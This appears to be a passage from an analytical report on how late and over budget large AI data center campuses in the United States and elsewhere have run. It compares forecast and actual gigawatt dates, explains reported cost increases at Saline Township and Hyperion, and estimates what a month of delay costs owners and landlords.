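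The best baseline for measuring delay is the schedule in force when construction starts, but hyperscalers rarely publish theirs. For five campuses, Epoch AI's forecasts from November 2025 can serve as a substitute. Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach a gigawatt of facility power in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February, a Microsoft site in Fayetteville, Georgia, in March, Meta's Prometheus in May and Abilene in July. Most of the construction time had passed when Epoch AI made these forecasts, and some of the delay had already happened, so slippage measured from them is probably too low. A campus can also miss its forecast because Epoch AI misjudged the date, even if the builder kept to its own schedule.

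The table uses the builder's own date where there is one. Epoch AI's site records now give IT power, so the gigawatt dates depend on the assumption that Epoch's usual ratios of facility power to IT power apply.

| Campus and milestone | First published date | Actual or latest expected date | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, 100,000 chips | No public target known | July 2024 | Unknown |
| Colossus 2, 1 GW | February 2026 (xAI) | By mid-June 2026 | Up to 4 months, 33% |
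| New Carlisle, 1 GW | January 2026 (Epoch AI) | March 2026 | 2 months, 9% |
| Abilene, buildings 3 and 4 | March 2026 (building permits) | Between June and 10 September 2026 | 3 to 6 months, 25% to 50% |
| Abilene, 1 GW | July 2026 (Epoch AI) | November 2026, estimated | 4 months, 15% |
| Prometheus, 1 GW | 2026 (Meta) | July 2027 | At least 6 months |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, building 1 | Early 2026 (Microsoft) | Between 16 April and 23 June 2026 | Up to 3 months |
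| Fairwater Atlanta (Fayetteville), four buildings | March 2026 (Epoch AI) | June 2026 | 3 months |
| Shackelford County, handover of building 1 | Late 2026 (Vantage) | February 2027 | At least 6 weeks |
| Milam County, building 1 complete | 15 October 2026 (state filing) | Unconfirmed in late November 2026 | Unknown |
| Denton and other Core Scientific sites, 250 MW | End of 2025 (Core Scientific) | After the end of 2025 | Late, by an unknown amount |
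| Ajman, United Arab Emirates, first phase | Third quarter of 2025 (Khazna) | December 2026, as announced in April 2025 | At least 15 months |

Khazna's data center in Ajman is the only one in the table outside the United States, and at 100 MW it is far smaller than the American campuses. China also has large sites, such as Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, Hebei province, where Globaia lists about 213,000 Nvidia H20 chips in January 2026. Without a target date, though, nobody can tell whether Alibaba was late.

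### Colossus and New Carlisle

xAI put its first Colossus cluster in an existing building. According to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, the company took over a closed Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, filled it with 100,000 H100 chips in 122 days and had the cluster running in July 2024. Reusing the factory saved the groundworks and the shell, which usually take between six and a half and ten and a half months. But the remaining stages, from electrical work to commissioning, normally take at least ten months even for a single 50 MW hall, and xAI needed four. The old factory explains only part of the speed.

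Colossus 2 also began with a warehouse. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that xAI bought it in March 2025 and had 200 MW running six months later. SemiAnalysis thought a gigawatt was possible three months after that, around December. xAI itself projected February 2026, twelve months after the start of construction.

Both dates were too early. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site's IT power at 239 MW in October 2025, 490 MW in early April 2026 and 946 MW in mid-June. At a ratio of 1.4 between facility and IT power, the campus had about 690 MW of facility power in April and 1.3 GW in June, so it passed a gigawatt during those ten weeks. The chip cluster sizes come from the IPO filing of SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The June date is less certain because Epoch AI inferred it from cooling equipment and turbines. Even so, xAI reached a gigawatt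 within sixteen months, and by late November Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest known AI data center, with 1,246 MW of IT power.

Amazon took longer but came closer to its forecast date. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first land clearing to February 2024 and estimates that 16 buildings were operating by 23 March 2026, with 910 MW of IT power, or nearly 1.1 GW of facility power. Cleanview also found from satellite images that the site passed a gigawatt in March. Epoch AI estimates that the site reached a gigawatt of IT power only in October, when buildings 17 and 18 opened. Those two took about nine months from finished roof to operation, instead of the usual five.

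Amazon describes a much faster project than Epoch AI does. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) repeats Amazon's account that construction began in September 2024 and that seven of 30 planned buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI estimates that the same seven buildings started up in June 2025, sixteen months after land clearing began. Amazon also considered the campus "fully operational" in October 2025, when Epoch AI counted only those seven buildings in use.

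### Abilene in pairs

Crusoe had never built a large data center before Abilene. Cleanview reports that five months before OpenAI announced Stargate, the company applied for a permit for a 360 MW gas plant, which Texas approved six days later. Crews began putting up the first two buildings in September 2024 and worked around the clock. Twelve months later, Crusoe announced that both were live.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives a slower timeline. It dates the land clearing to the end of May 2024, so the first building took 16 months from bare ground. Epoch AI also doubts that the second building was ready in September 2025, because a satellite image from that month shows trucks and construction equipment still beside it. It uses 24 December as that building's operating date, which is when a state filing said the data halls would be complete. By these dates, the first two buildings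 took 12 and 15 months from when the first walls went up.

The first pair also had the advantage of a 200 MW substation already on the site, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, which Epoch AI judged large enough for both buildings. The rest of the campus needed a one-gigawatt substation, which still wasn't finished in January 2026.

According to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*, extreme weather caused one of the first winter's multi-day outages by affecting the liquid cooling, and the outage damaged relations between OpenAI and Crusoe. An outage after opening doesn't count as slippage, but the tenant loses computing time, as it would with a late opening. The outage may also be a result of building quickly, if the crews had less time for commissioning.

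In March 2026 Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the campus from 1.2 GW to about 2.1 GW. Bloomberg's sources blamed financing, slow power supply and changes in OpenAI's forecasts of demand, according to TechRadar. Sachin Katti of OpenAI said only that the company had decided to put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then leased the two expansion buildings from Crusoe, according to *OpenAI*, an entry in Baxtel's data center directory. A tracker that listed the expansion as cancelled because OpenAI withdrew would therefore be wrong about the buildings.

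Sources disagree about when the third and fourth buildings opened. Crusoe began them in March 2025 and, according to the building permits, planned to finish in March 2026. On 17 April, Epoch AI reported that four buildings were operating, but in June, Cleanview wrote that the third and fourth were still not online, citing a recent press release from Crusoe.

Cleanview was right about April. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI withdrew its four-building count on 22 April, five days after publishing it, because an Oracle post implied that only 200 MW was running. That figure matches the first two buildings. Epoch AI now estimates that the second pair opened on 23 May, allowing one month after Oracle's post. A press release from the builder is better evidence, and it makes June or later more likely. The latest possible date is 10 September, when Oracle told investors that it had delivered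 six of the eight buildings to its customer, with 618 MW of IT power.

The second pair was therefore three to six months late if the permit date meant chips in use, and the delay was mostly in stages that satellite images don't show. If the date meant a finished building, Crusoe may have met it, because both buildings looked complete in satellite images on 24 March.

The plan for these buildings was also ambitious. It allowed twelve months, the same as the record time for the first pair, and Crusoe probably set it before that pair was finished. If Epoch AI is right that building 2 took 15 months, the second pair may have been hardly any slower than the first. Cleanview is right that the later buildings fell behind schedule, but much of the delay is due to how ambitious the schedule was.

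Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings began operating around 1 November, which would take the campus to 824 MW of IT power and about 1.15 GW of facility power. No company had confirmed this, and Oracle gave no date for them in September. Epoch AI noticed that building 8 looked in March much as building 3 had the previous September. It used an April opening for building 3, seven months later, and assumed that building 8 would take the same time. If building 3 opened in June or later, the same reasoning puts building 8's opening around December 2026 at the earliest.

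### Prometheus and the two Fairwaters

Meta's Prometheus campus is the clearest case of buildings being ready before their power supply. ITPro describes Prometheus as a one-gigawatt cluster and reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it would come online in 2026. Conventional buildings on the campus were already running in January, so Meta kept that promise if the first capacity counts, but it will almost certainly miss the date for the full gigawatt.

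Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* tracks the fabric tents that Meta put up as data halls to save time. By 18 May 2026, five of the six southern tents looked structurally complete, but crews were still working on the gas plant next to them. Infrared drone video from 31 August showed heat coming from the roof vents of four of the six, while the plant was running at about 69% of its rated capacity. Another twelve tents to the north looked finished but were idle. Each group of six needed its own gas plant, and the turbines at the nearest one were not running.

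Epoch AI expected both plants to be fully working by the end of November, which would bring the campus to 676 MW of IT power. Three more buildings from the developer Vantage should take facility power past a gigawatt in July 2027. The last six tents must wait for a third gas plant, due in the third quarter of 2028, about two years after Meta finished putting them up. The tents still helped, because four of them would otherwise not have been running in August, but for the others, faster construction only meant a longer wait for power.

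Microsoft presented its Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, as ahead of schedule. Construction Digital's *Microsoft's AI Megasite* had given early 2026 as the opening date. Oladimeji (2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in April that the campus was going live early, and that the company confirmed full operation on 23 June. W.Media's *Microsoft's US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026) repeats the claim. But neither April nor June is earlier than the published date of early 2026. Microsoft may have had a later internal or contractual date, in which case the project could have been early by that date and slightly late by the published one.

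Full operation also referred to only one building. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* lists that building at 369 MW of IT power, 16% of the 2,263 MW planned for the campus. The second building, which Microsoft had expected to complete by late 2026, should open around February 2027. Microsoft has redesigned the rest of the campus as nine buildings. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that the whole campus would be running by September 2027, and it now forecasts May 2028. Because of the redesign, that eight-month difference isn't purely a delay in carrying out the original plan.

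Most of the apparent miss at Fayetteville comes from a change in the estimated size. Epoch AI had described the site as a borderline gigawatt, but its *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* now gives the four buildings 636 MW of IT power, or roughly 760 MW of facility power. Recording the site as a gigawatt campus that never reached a gigawatt would count Epoch AI's error as Microsoft's. The second pair of buildings opened in June 2026, three months after the forecast date and eight months after the first pair.

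### Core Scientific's dates

Core Scientific, which began as a bitcoin miner, shows how a newer builder can lose time in small steps. Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstruct the sequence of delays from the company's statements to investors. Its first target, to begin deliveries to CoreWeave by mid-2025, covered Denton and several other sites.

The next quarterly report set the target of 250 MW by the end of 2025, added 70 MW to the plan for Denton, and described the permit problems there as resolved. A mid-2025 filing reported further delays and moved more of the work toward the end of the year. A satellite image of Denton on 29 October showed several buildings with no chillers. Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that the company would miss the target and warned their clients.

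None of these problems was unusual. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that experienced operators run into the same ones but allow for them in their schedules and budgets. Denton fits that argument, but almost any late project by a new builder would too. A fair test would also need experienced builders' original schedules, which are mostly private.

By early 2025 the company had enlarged the project, changed its design to suit a new chip, and reported trouble with permits. Each of these was a reason for a forecaster to expect a delay, months before anyone could see that the chillers were missing.

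### Doubts about Shackelford and Milam

In April 2026 the *Financial Times* published doubts from the analytics group SynMax about two campuses that OpenAI's partners were building in Texas. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* summarizes those doubts. At Vantage's ten-building campus in Shackelford County, SynMax saw six cleared plots, only one of which showed signs of development. It thought Vantage might deliver one building by the end of 2026 but that 2027 was more realistic. At SB Energy's campus in Milam County, it saw only one building under construction.

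The companies denied that anything was late. OpenAI said its building program was on schedule, and Oracle said each of its data centers for OpenAI was "moving forward on time". SB Energy expected Milam to be among the fastest data centers of its kind ever delivered.

Other observers saw more progress than SynMax did. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* describes an image from 14 April that shows steel frames going up for three buildings and a roof going onto the first. At Milam, Baxtel reports that both buildings were going up that month. Steel goes up quickly, so images taken a week or two apart could explain some of the difference.

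SynMax's conclusion about Shackelford has held up better than its description of the site. Texas filings give 15 February 2027 as the completion date for the first building. Epoch AI adds six months for installation and commissioning, so it expects chips to be in use in August 2027. Vantage had promised to hand over the building in late 2026, so if the filings are right, the handover will be late by at least six weeks, a modest delay. Oracle's denial could still be accurate if its contract set a later date.

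Some of the apparent delay at Shackelford came from a misreading. Tom's Hardware gives the second half of 2026 as the delivery date for the whole 1.4 GW project, but Vantage gave that date for only one building. The filings put the tenth building's completion in May 2028, so anyone comparing the two dates would wrongly record a delay of a year and a half or more.

Power supply may be less likely to delay the first buildings than the later ones. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the state approved 620 gas engines for the campus on 19 November, after pausing such permits for two months. An earlier permit covered 709 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the full campus needs about 2 GW, so the earlier permit could supply roughly three of the ten buildings.

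At Milam, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Freebird Data Center Phase 1* (2026) gives the first building a start date of 20 October 2025 and a completion date of 15 October 2026. The completion date was plausible in the spring, because crews were roofing the building in late March, and if they finished in April, the usual five months of fitting-out would have ended around September. But in late November 2026 Baxtel still listed the campus as under construction, with 2027 as its planned year. That status covers both buildings, so the first could have been structurally complete by then, but SB Energy's confident denial remains unproven.

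Signs of delay had appeared before SynMax's report. In late 2025, Bloomberg's sources said that Oracle had delayed some of its OpenAI sites from 2027 to 2028 because labor and materials were scarce, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle reportedly delays several new OpenAI data centers because of shortages*. The sites were not named, so it is unclear whether Shackelford was among them. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the two companies were seeking sites of only 20 to 30 MW while their gigawatt projects lagged. Rising demand would have led them to look for small sites even if every large one had been on time.

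### What a dozen cases can support

The most consistent result is that completion dates move later. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five campuses would each reach one gigawatt, and none reached it by the forecast month. If early and late were equally likely, all five would be late about 3% of the time (0.5^5). The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because one forecaster made all five forecasts and changed its view of what was being built at two of the sites. The result fits Ansar's claim that nine in ten data centers are late, but it would also fit many other rates.

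The forecast errors are larger as a share of the time that remained. In November 2025, New Carlisle was forecast to need two more months and took four. Colossus 2 took up to seven months instead of three, and Abilene took about twelve instead of eight. Prometheus will probably need twenty months instead of six, although part of that change reflects Epoch AI's decision in April 2026 to exclude some of the buildings it had counted. A percentage uplift based on total duration would have been too small when applied to the remaining time. Outsiders also see the last stage least well, so a campus that looks nearly finished should get a larger percentage allowance on its remaining time than a new one gets on its full schedule.

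Outside analysts also tend to move their dates for past milestones later. Around June 2026, Epoch AI listed Prometheus as having computing power equal to 760,000 H100 chips from late May. After the infrared flights, it put the figure at 536,000 at the end of August. The same list gave June as the expected date for the 17th and 18th buildings at New Carlisle, and the date is now October. The date for Colossus 2 became about two weeks earlier. Forecasters who calibrate on such lists should wait a few months before treating a recent opening date as final.

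Colossus 2 was the fastest of the three campuses to reach a gigawatt, but it had the largest percentage slippage because xAI had promised the most ambitious schedule. It took 16 months at most, compared with 25 for New Carlisle and about 30 for Abilene. A customer who needed a gigawatt as soon as possible would still have done best with xAI, provided its other plans didn't depend on delivery in February. The three durations average just under 24 months, almost the same as the median forecast for the invented campus, though with only three cases that agreement is partly luck.

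The record is mixed on whether later phases go faster, though repetition should help. xAI sped up, adding about 250 MW of IT power between October and April and 456 MW in the next ten weeks. Amazon slowed down at New Carlisle, adding 512 MW in the nine months to March 2026 and 127 MW in the following seven. At Abilene, the second pair of buildings took about as long as the first or somewhat longer.

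Power supply explains these differences better than learning does. Builders start with the part of a site that already has electricity, as they did with the buildings near Abilene's old substation. Later phases must wait for new substations and gas plants. The pace of a first phase is therefore a poor guide to the rest of the campus unless power for the later buildings is already in place.

The experienced builders in this group weren't consistently faster than the newcomers. xAI and Crusoe, both newcomers, were the fastest, while Meta, which has built many data centers, has finished halls that lack power. Experience may matter more for meeting announced dates. Core Scientific and DataOne, the developer in New Jersey, missed their own announced dates, while Microsoft stayed within about three months of its public target. Amazon can't be judged on this measure because it seems to have announced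 no date for its gigawatt.

### Which campuses get counted

The campuses that have reached a gigawatt so far are bound to be faster than average. If five campuses start together and take 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 months, only two will be finished after 22 months. Those two will have taken an average of 18 months, while the average for all five is 24. Shackelford, Milam and Project Jupiter all started in the second half of 2025, so each would have had to beat or nearly match Colossus 2's build time to reach a gigawatt by November 2026.

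Abandoned projects are missing as well. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. That rule is sensible for measuring capacity, but it excludes the roughly 30% of large data center plans that developers abandon before breaking ground, so readers can't use the table to estimate whether a newly announced campus will be built.

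News coverage biases the sample in the opposite direction, toward delayed campuses. Knuhtsen and colleagues chose New Jersey, Denton and Project Jupiter as examples of delay, and reporters wrote about Shackelford because SynMax doubted it. A campus that opens on schedule attracts little attention. The average slippage in the table would therefore mostly reflect how many troubled sites the table happened to include.

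A forecaster can still use the durations, with an allowance for the slow campuses that haven't finished yet. For example, the campuses Epoch AI had tracked took a median of two to two and a half years from land clearing to a gigawatt, which would put Milam around January 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* estimates the end of 2028 instead, because delays are more likely than early finishes and the record is short. At Shackelford, the state filings and Epoch AI's six-month allowance put the fifth building, which would complete the first gigawatt of facility power, in March 2028. That is 31 months after land clearing began, slightly longer than the range for earlier campuses.

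## What the first campuses show about costs

Satellite images can show when a campus opened, but not what it cost, so outsiders have to rely on figures that companies, officials and reporters give for different purposes. The reported prices of two unfinished campuses have risen sharply, but these increases are not cost overruns. The figure for Oracle's campus in Saline Township, Michigan, rose 129%, from $7 billion at its announcement in October 2025 to $16 billion at its financing in April 2026. The figure for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana rose 400%, from $10 billion to $50 billion, in under two years.

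### Three reasons a price can rise

The price of a campus can rise because each gigawatt costs more, because the owner decides to build more, or because the later figure includes things the first one left out. A simple formula separates the three:

Change in cost = (Q₁ − Q₀) × p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) × Q₁ + N

Q is capacity in gigawatts, and p is the price per gigawatt of the items that both figures include. The subscript 0 marks the first figure and 1 the later one. N is the cost of items that only the later figure includes.

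Suppose a developer announces a 1 GW campus for $10 billion and later raises the price to $25 billion. The plan is now for 1.5 GW, the buildings cost $12 billion per gigawatt, and the total includes a $7 billion gas plant. Of the $15 billion increase, $5 billion comes from the extra 0.5 GW at the original price, $3 billion from paying $2 billion more per gigawatt for all 1.5 GW, and $7 billion from the gas plant. The clear overrun is the $3 billion, which is 20% of the $15 billion that 1.5 GW would have cost at the original price, though a headline could call the whole increase a 150% overrun.

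The gas plant is harder to classify. Its cost is an overrun if the developer expected a grid connection and then had to build the plant instead, but not if the developer had always meant to pay for it from a separate budget.

Cost per gigawatt is a better measure of price than cost per square foot. *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag* (Tolomia, 2026) cites ConstructConnect, a construction data company, which put the average data center at $960 per square foot in the year to November 2025, up 80% from $534 a year earlier. An index of cost per watt for ordinary air-cooled data centers rose only 5.5%. The difference probably arose because developers were fitting more power and cooling equipment into each square foot.

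### Saline Township

Related Digital is developing the Saline campus for Oracle, which will use it to provide computing power to OpenAI. At least six numbers for the campus's cost or value have appeared in public.

| Date | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $4.8 billion | Value in the court settlement that let the project go ahead |
| October 2025 | More than $7 billion | Value reported by *The Wall Street Journal* |
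| Before April 2026 | $10 billion | Early estimate of the development cost |
| April 2026 | $16 billion | Financing for construction and development |
| June 2026 | $56 billion | The $16 billion plus $40 billion for Oracle to equip the buildings |
| July 2026 | $43 billion | Oracle's own valuation, for a local tax break |

The $7 billion figure came from the *Journal*, which reported that the Saline Township project's value would "top" $7 billion, according to the news site Bridge Michigan. It was never a published budget. *Gov. Whitmer Announces Open AI, Oracle Behind Saline Township Data Center*, from the governor's office, describes the project only as "multi-billion-dollar." Oladimeji (2026) puts the early estimate at $10 billion.

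Added capacity explains almost none of the increase. The October 2025 plan was for 1.4 GW and three buildings of 550,000 square feet each, and Related Digital (2026) still described three buildings when it announced the $16 billion. ENR's *Oracle's $16B Michigan Data Center Secures Financing as Power Contracts Face Appeals* also lists a core building and two substations that the first announcement didn't mention, but the core building increases the floor space by only about 5%.

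Inflation can't explain much of the increase at Saline either, although Tolomia presents the project as an example of rising construction costs across the industry. The property firm JLL expects construction costs per megawatt to rise by 6% in 2026, which would add $0.4 billion to a $7 billion project. Even a 15% rise would add only about $1 billion.

Most of the other $8 billion or more must come from items left out of the first figure or from underestimates in it. Contingency and interest are two possible omissions that are easy to estimate. The credit rating agency KBRA (2026) reports a contingency of about 12.4% of the project budget, or $2.0 billion if the budget is $16 billion. The law firm Paul Hastings (2026), which advised the banks on the deal, describes $14 billion of 7.5% notes that pay for the "development, construction and ownership" of the campus. Interest on the notes from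 May 2026 until the last building is due in January 2028 would be about $1.8 billion. If the $16 billion includes both items and the $7 billion included neither, they explain $3.8 billion of the $9 billion increase. Inflation explains another $0.4 billion, which leaves almost $5 billion unexplained. Tolomia reports that the developer didn't answer questions about the difference.

The unexplained part could be a real increase in the expected cost, but the first figure of $7 billion was implausibly low. It works out at about $5 billion per gigawatt, less than half of JLL's 2026 average of $11.3 billion. The April figure of $16 billion works out at $11.6 billion per gigawatt. A forecaster should therefore measure any overrun at Saline from the $16 billion rather than the $7 billion.

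The later figures show how much a stated cost can depend on its purpose. Daily Press' *Saline data center brings out bigwigs* (2026) gives the $56 billion total. A month later, Oracle asked for a 50% cut in local taxes on real and personal property that it valued at $43 billion, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026). A promoter seeking approval may gain from a low figure, but here a higher figure meant a larger tax break. Gardner's *Massive data center wins local tax break* (2026) put the break at $147 million a year on Oracle's valuation and less than $20 million on the settlement's figure of $4.8 billion. WEMU's *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle* (2026) reported that the township approved the smaller break on a Tuesday in July, then accepted the $43 billion figure that Friday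 on its lawyers' advice.

### Hyperion

Much of the increase in the expected cost of Meta's Hyperion campus comes from a decision to build two and a half times as much. *Meta's Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town* (Stan, 2026) describes the campus as having "ballooned" in cost. The 2024 plan was for $10 billion and 4 million square feet, and Meta now expects to spend up to $50 billion and finish in 2036 (李, *Meta再砸400亿美元，加码路易斯安那州数据中心*). *5 ГВт за $50 млрд* (ServerNews, 2026) reports that planned capacity has risen from 2 GW to 5 GW. Floor space has grown in the same proportion, to 10 million square feet (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center*).

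The formula uses the original price of $5 billion per gigawatt, so the extra 3 GW accounts for $15 billion of the $40 billion increase. The remaining $25 billion is some mixture of higher prices and new items. At the new price of $10 billion per gigawatt, the extra capacity would account for $30 billion and everything else for $10 billion.

The public figures don't allow a finer split, because they probably don't measure the same thing. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes a total investment of about $30 billion for roughly 2 GW when investors financed Hyperion in October 2025, or $15 billion per gigawatt. If the $50 billion covered the same items, the price per gigawatt would have fallen by a third, to $10 billion, while construction costs were rising. The $30 billion may include interest, but subtracting three years' interest on the $27 billion of debt, about $5.3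 billion, still leaves more than $12 billion per gigawatt.

News reports differ on what the $50 billion pays for. In *Meta expands Louisiana data center in $50B AI push, boosting rural community*, Compton (2026) calls it a $50 billion expansion, which could mean that it pays only for the additional 3 GW. Baeza Garcia treats it as the whole infrastructure budget. The $50 billion can't include all the chips, which would cost at least $130 billion for 5 GW at Epoch AI's price. Meta is also paying for ten power plants, about 240 miles of transmission lines and about $1 billion of local roads and water systems, and it is unclear how much of that the $50 billion includes.

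### What a gigawatt costs

Cost estimates for finished campuses agree with each other more closely than announced costs do. The table gives costs per gigawatt of facility power where the source makes that clear, and excludes land costs.

| Part of the campus | Cost per gigawatt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Typical powered shell | $9–11 billion | Cleanview |
| Data center facility | $11 billion | Van Nieuwerburgh |
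| Substations and grid works | $2 billion | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| Buildings with on-site gas plants | $19.2 billion | Crusoe's chief executive, quoted by Cleanview |
| Chips and other computing hardware | $28 billion | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| Saline, construction and development | $11.6 billion | $16 billion for 1.38 GW |
| Saline, computing hardware | $29 billion | $40 billion for 1.38 GW |

Van Nieuwerburgh's total is $41 billion per gigawatt, almost the same as Saline's $40 billion. However, KBRA gives Saline's capacity as 974 MW, which is probably its IT power. At that capacity, Oracle's hardware costs $41 billion per gigawatt, well above the Epoch AI figure of $26 billion used for the invented campus. Newer chips may cost more per watt, or Oracle may be counting other equipment. OpenAI's *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (2025) implies about $56 billion per gigawatt for the whole Stargate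 program, but it gives only minimums of 8 GW and $450 billion.

Crusoe's $19.2 billion is roughly twice the price of a typical shell. Cleanview also calculates that it is more than double what one of Amazon's partners plans to spend on a grid-connected project in Texas. An OpenAI engineer told The Information that Crusoe's approach of failing and trying again "has definitely not been cheap". But the costs aren't directly comparable, because a campus on the grid pays for power plants through its electricity bills. Some of the difference may also come from the buildings, since Tolomia reports that facilities dense enough for AI can cost $20 million per megawatt or more. Without Crusoe's original budget, outsiders can't tell whether any of the $19.2 billion is an overrun.

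The extra money could still be worth spending if it opens a campus sooner. Crusoe's price is about $9 billion per gigawatt above the middle of Cleanview's range. At Hunt Ryan's estimate of $29 million a day in revenue, opening ten months earlier would bring in about that much, before running costs.

### Why chips limit the overrun

An owner can order chips shortly before the building is ready, at a price the supplier has quoted, so their cost is more predictable than the cost of construction. Suppose a $40 billion campus consists of $10 billion of construction and $30 billion of computing hardware. If construction goes 60% over budget and the hardware costs what the owner expected, the whole campus costs $46 billion. That is 15% over budget, because construction was only a quarter of the planned cost.

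This protection disappears if chip prices rise. A 20% increase on $30 billion of hardware would add $6 billion, the same as the construction overrun. The protection also doesn't help a developer that never buys the chips. At Saline, a 60% overrun on construction would add 17% to the $56 billion total, but for Related Digital and its investors, the project would be 60% over budget.

Some of the inputs builders complain about most have little effect on the total cost. Tolomia reports that the price of large transformers has risen 77% since 2019, but estimates that further increases would add tens of millions of dollars per project. At the 2024 US average for data center sites, $244,000 an acre, Saline's 700 acres would have cost about $170 million, or 1% of the construction and development budget. If a transformer takes two and a half years to arrive, the delay can do far more damage than the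 higher price.

### What a month of delay costs

When a campus is late, its owner pays interest on money already spent and loses revenue from computing that customers can't yet use. If the chips have arrived, they also lose value while they sit idle. The example below shows the cost of one month's delay for the invented gigawatt campus, which has $14 billion of buildings and power and $26 billion of chips. It assumes that the owner has paid in full for whatever has been delivered, pays 7.5% interest (the rate on the Saline notes), and expects the chips to lose their value evenly over five years.

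| Per gigawatt per month | Chips delivered and idle | Chip delivery postponed |
|---|---|---|
| Interest on buildings and power | $0.09 billion | $0.09 billion |
| Interest on chips | $0.16 billion | none |
| Chips' loss of value | $0.43 billion | none |
| Total carrying cost | $0.68 billion | $0.09 billion |
| Revenue the owner doesn't receive that month | $0.88 billion | $0.88 billion |

The last two rows shouldn't be added together, because the revenue was supposed to cover the carrying cost. If the chips are already on site, they will be obsolete on about the same date whether or not the campus opens late, so the owner permanently loses a month's revenue. The loss is $0.88 billion minus any savings on electricity and other running costs, which may be small. ENR reports that Oracle's subsidiary must pay for at least 80% of its contracted electricity demand at Saline, even if it uses less.

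If the owner postpones delivery of the chips, their five-year life starts later, and most of the revenue is delayed rather than lost. The owner pays $0.09 billion in interest on the empty buildings and waits longer for its profit. It may also lose customers or find that rental prices have fallen. But the carrying cost is 87% lower, so an owner gains a lot from learning about a delay before the chips ship.

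Hunt Ryan's revenue estimate is at the low end. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) uses benchmarks that come to about $1.2 billion per gigawatt per month for a hyperscaler, $1.7 billion for a company that specialises in renting out AI chips, and $0.2 billion for a landlord that leases out the building. Even the hyperscaler figure may be low, because SynMax bases it on chips that rent for at least $3 an hour, and a gigawatt running continuously at that price would earn $2 billion a month.

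Replacing the missing computing can cost even more. SynMax reports that Google is renting 110,000 chips at xAI's Colossus 2 for about $920 million a month. If the chips are in standard 120-kilowatt racks, the rent is about $5 billion per gigawatt per month. Google may be paying for newer chips or immediate access, so its rent is a better guide to what a company in a hurry will pay than to what an average campus earns.

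### Who pays for a delay

The contract determines how much of this loss each company bears. At Saline, Oracle bears much of it under the leases. According to KBRA, rent starts on fixed dates, and Oracle can't cancel if delivery is late. The construction schedule leaves a substantial cushion before those dates, so a short delay may not cost anyone any rent. If the delay were longer, Oracle would apparently have to start paying for buildings it couldn't yet use. It would also bear the cost of any idle chips, since it is buying the $40 billion of equipment.

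Related Digital and its investors are more exposed to construction costs. The general contractor, Walbridge, works under a guaranteed maximum price, so it should have to pay any costs above that price unless the owner changes the job. The $2.0 billion contingency could absorb a 14% rise in the rest of the budget. Related's parent company has also given a limited guarantee during construction. The bondholders need these protections because KBRA expects rent to exceed debt payments by only 14% on average. Even so, The Star's *Oracle’s US$16bil data centre financing wraps* (2026) reports that the bonds sold slightly below face value, so investors wanted a yield slightly above the 7.5% coupon.

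Other contracts, such as the one between Nebius and Microsoft in New Jersey, put more of the risk on the supplier. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) describes riskier bonds in which a hyperscaler's support begins only when rent does, is capped, or doesn't exist. If construction goes wrong, the bondholders can lose money. The law firm advises landlords not to let tenants cancel over power cuts, and to cap any reduction in rent. The firm worked on both the Saline and Hyperion financings, so its advice is a good guide to what lenders want, but not to what a typical tenant accepts.

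At Hyperion, Meta has kept more freedom to leave. Van Nieuwerburgh describes five consecutive four-year leases starting in 2029. Meta can give up part of the campus at each renewal, but if that part then sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta must pay the difference, which protects lenders. The interest rate on the project's debt is at least one percentage point higher than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly, which adds over $5 billion in interest over the life of the bonds.

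Utility customers could also lose money. Michigan's attorney general has questioned whether Oracle's collateral would protect them if the campus used less power than planned or its operator went bankrupt. Outsiders can't check, because the public versions of the power contracts leave out the commercial terms.

### Whether cost or time is the larger risk

For a company that owns the chips, delay is usually a larger risk than a cost overrun once the chips have arrived. In the forecast, the invented campus opened about six months late on average, which would cost $5.4 billion in revenue at Hunt Ryan's rate and about $7 billion at SynMax's rate for hyperscalers. The expected cost overrun was $5.7 billion, but that assumed a 10% increase in chip prices. If chip prices hold, the overrun is about $3.1 billion. If the company postpones the chips, the overrun becomes the larger risk, because the carrying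 cost of a six-month delay is then only about $0.5 billion.

For a landlord, by contrast, a construction overrun can cost more than a delay. Six months without rent would cost about $1.2 billion per gigawatt at SynMax's rate, less than half of the $3.1 billion construction overrun. If the tenant must start paying on a fixed date, as at Saline, a delay costs the landlord even less.

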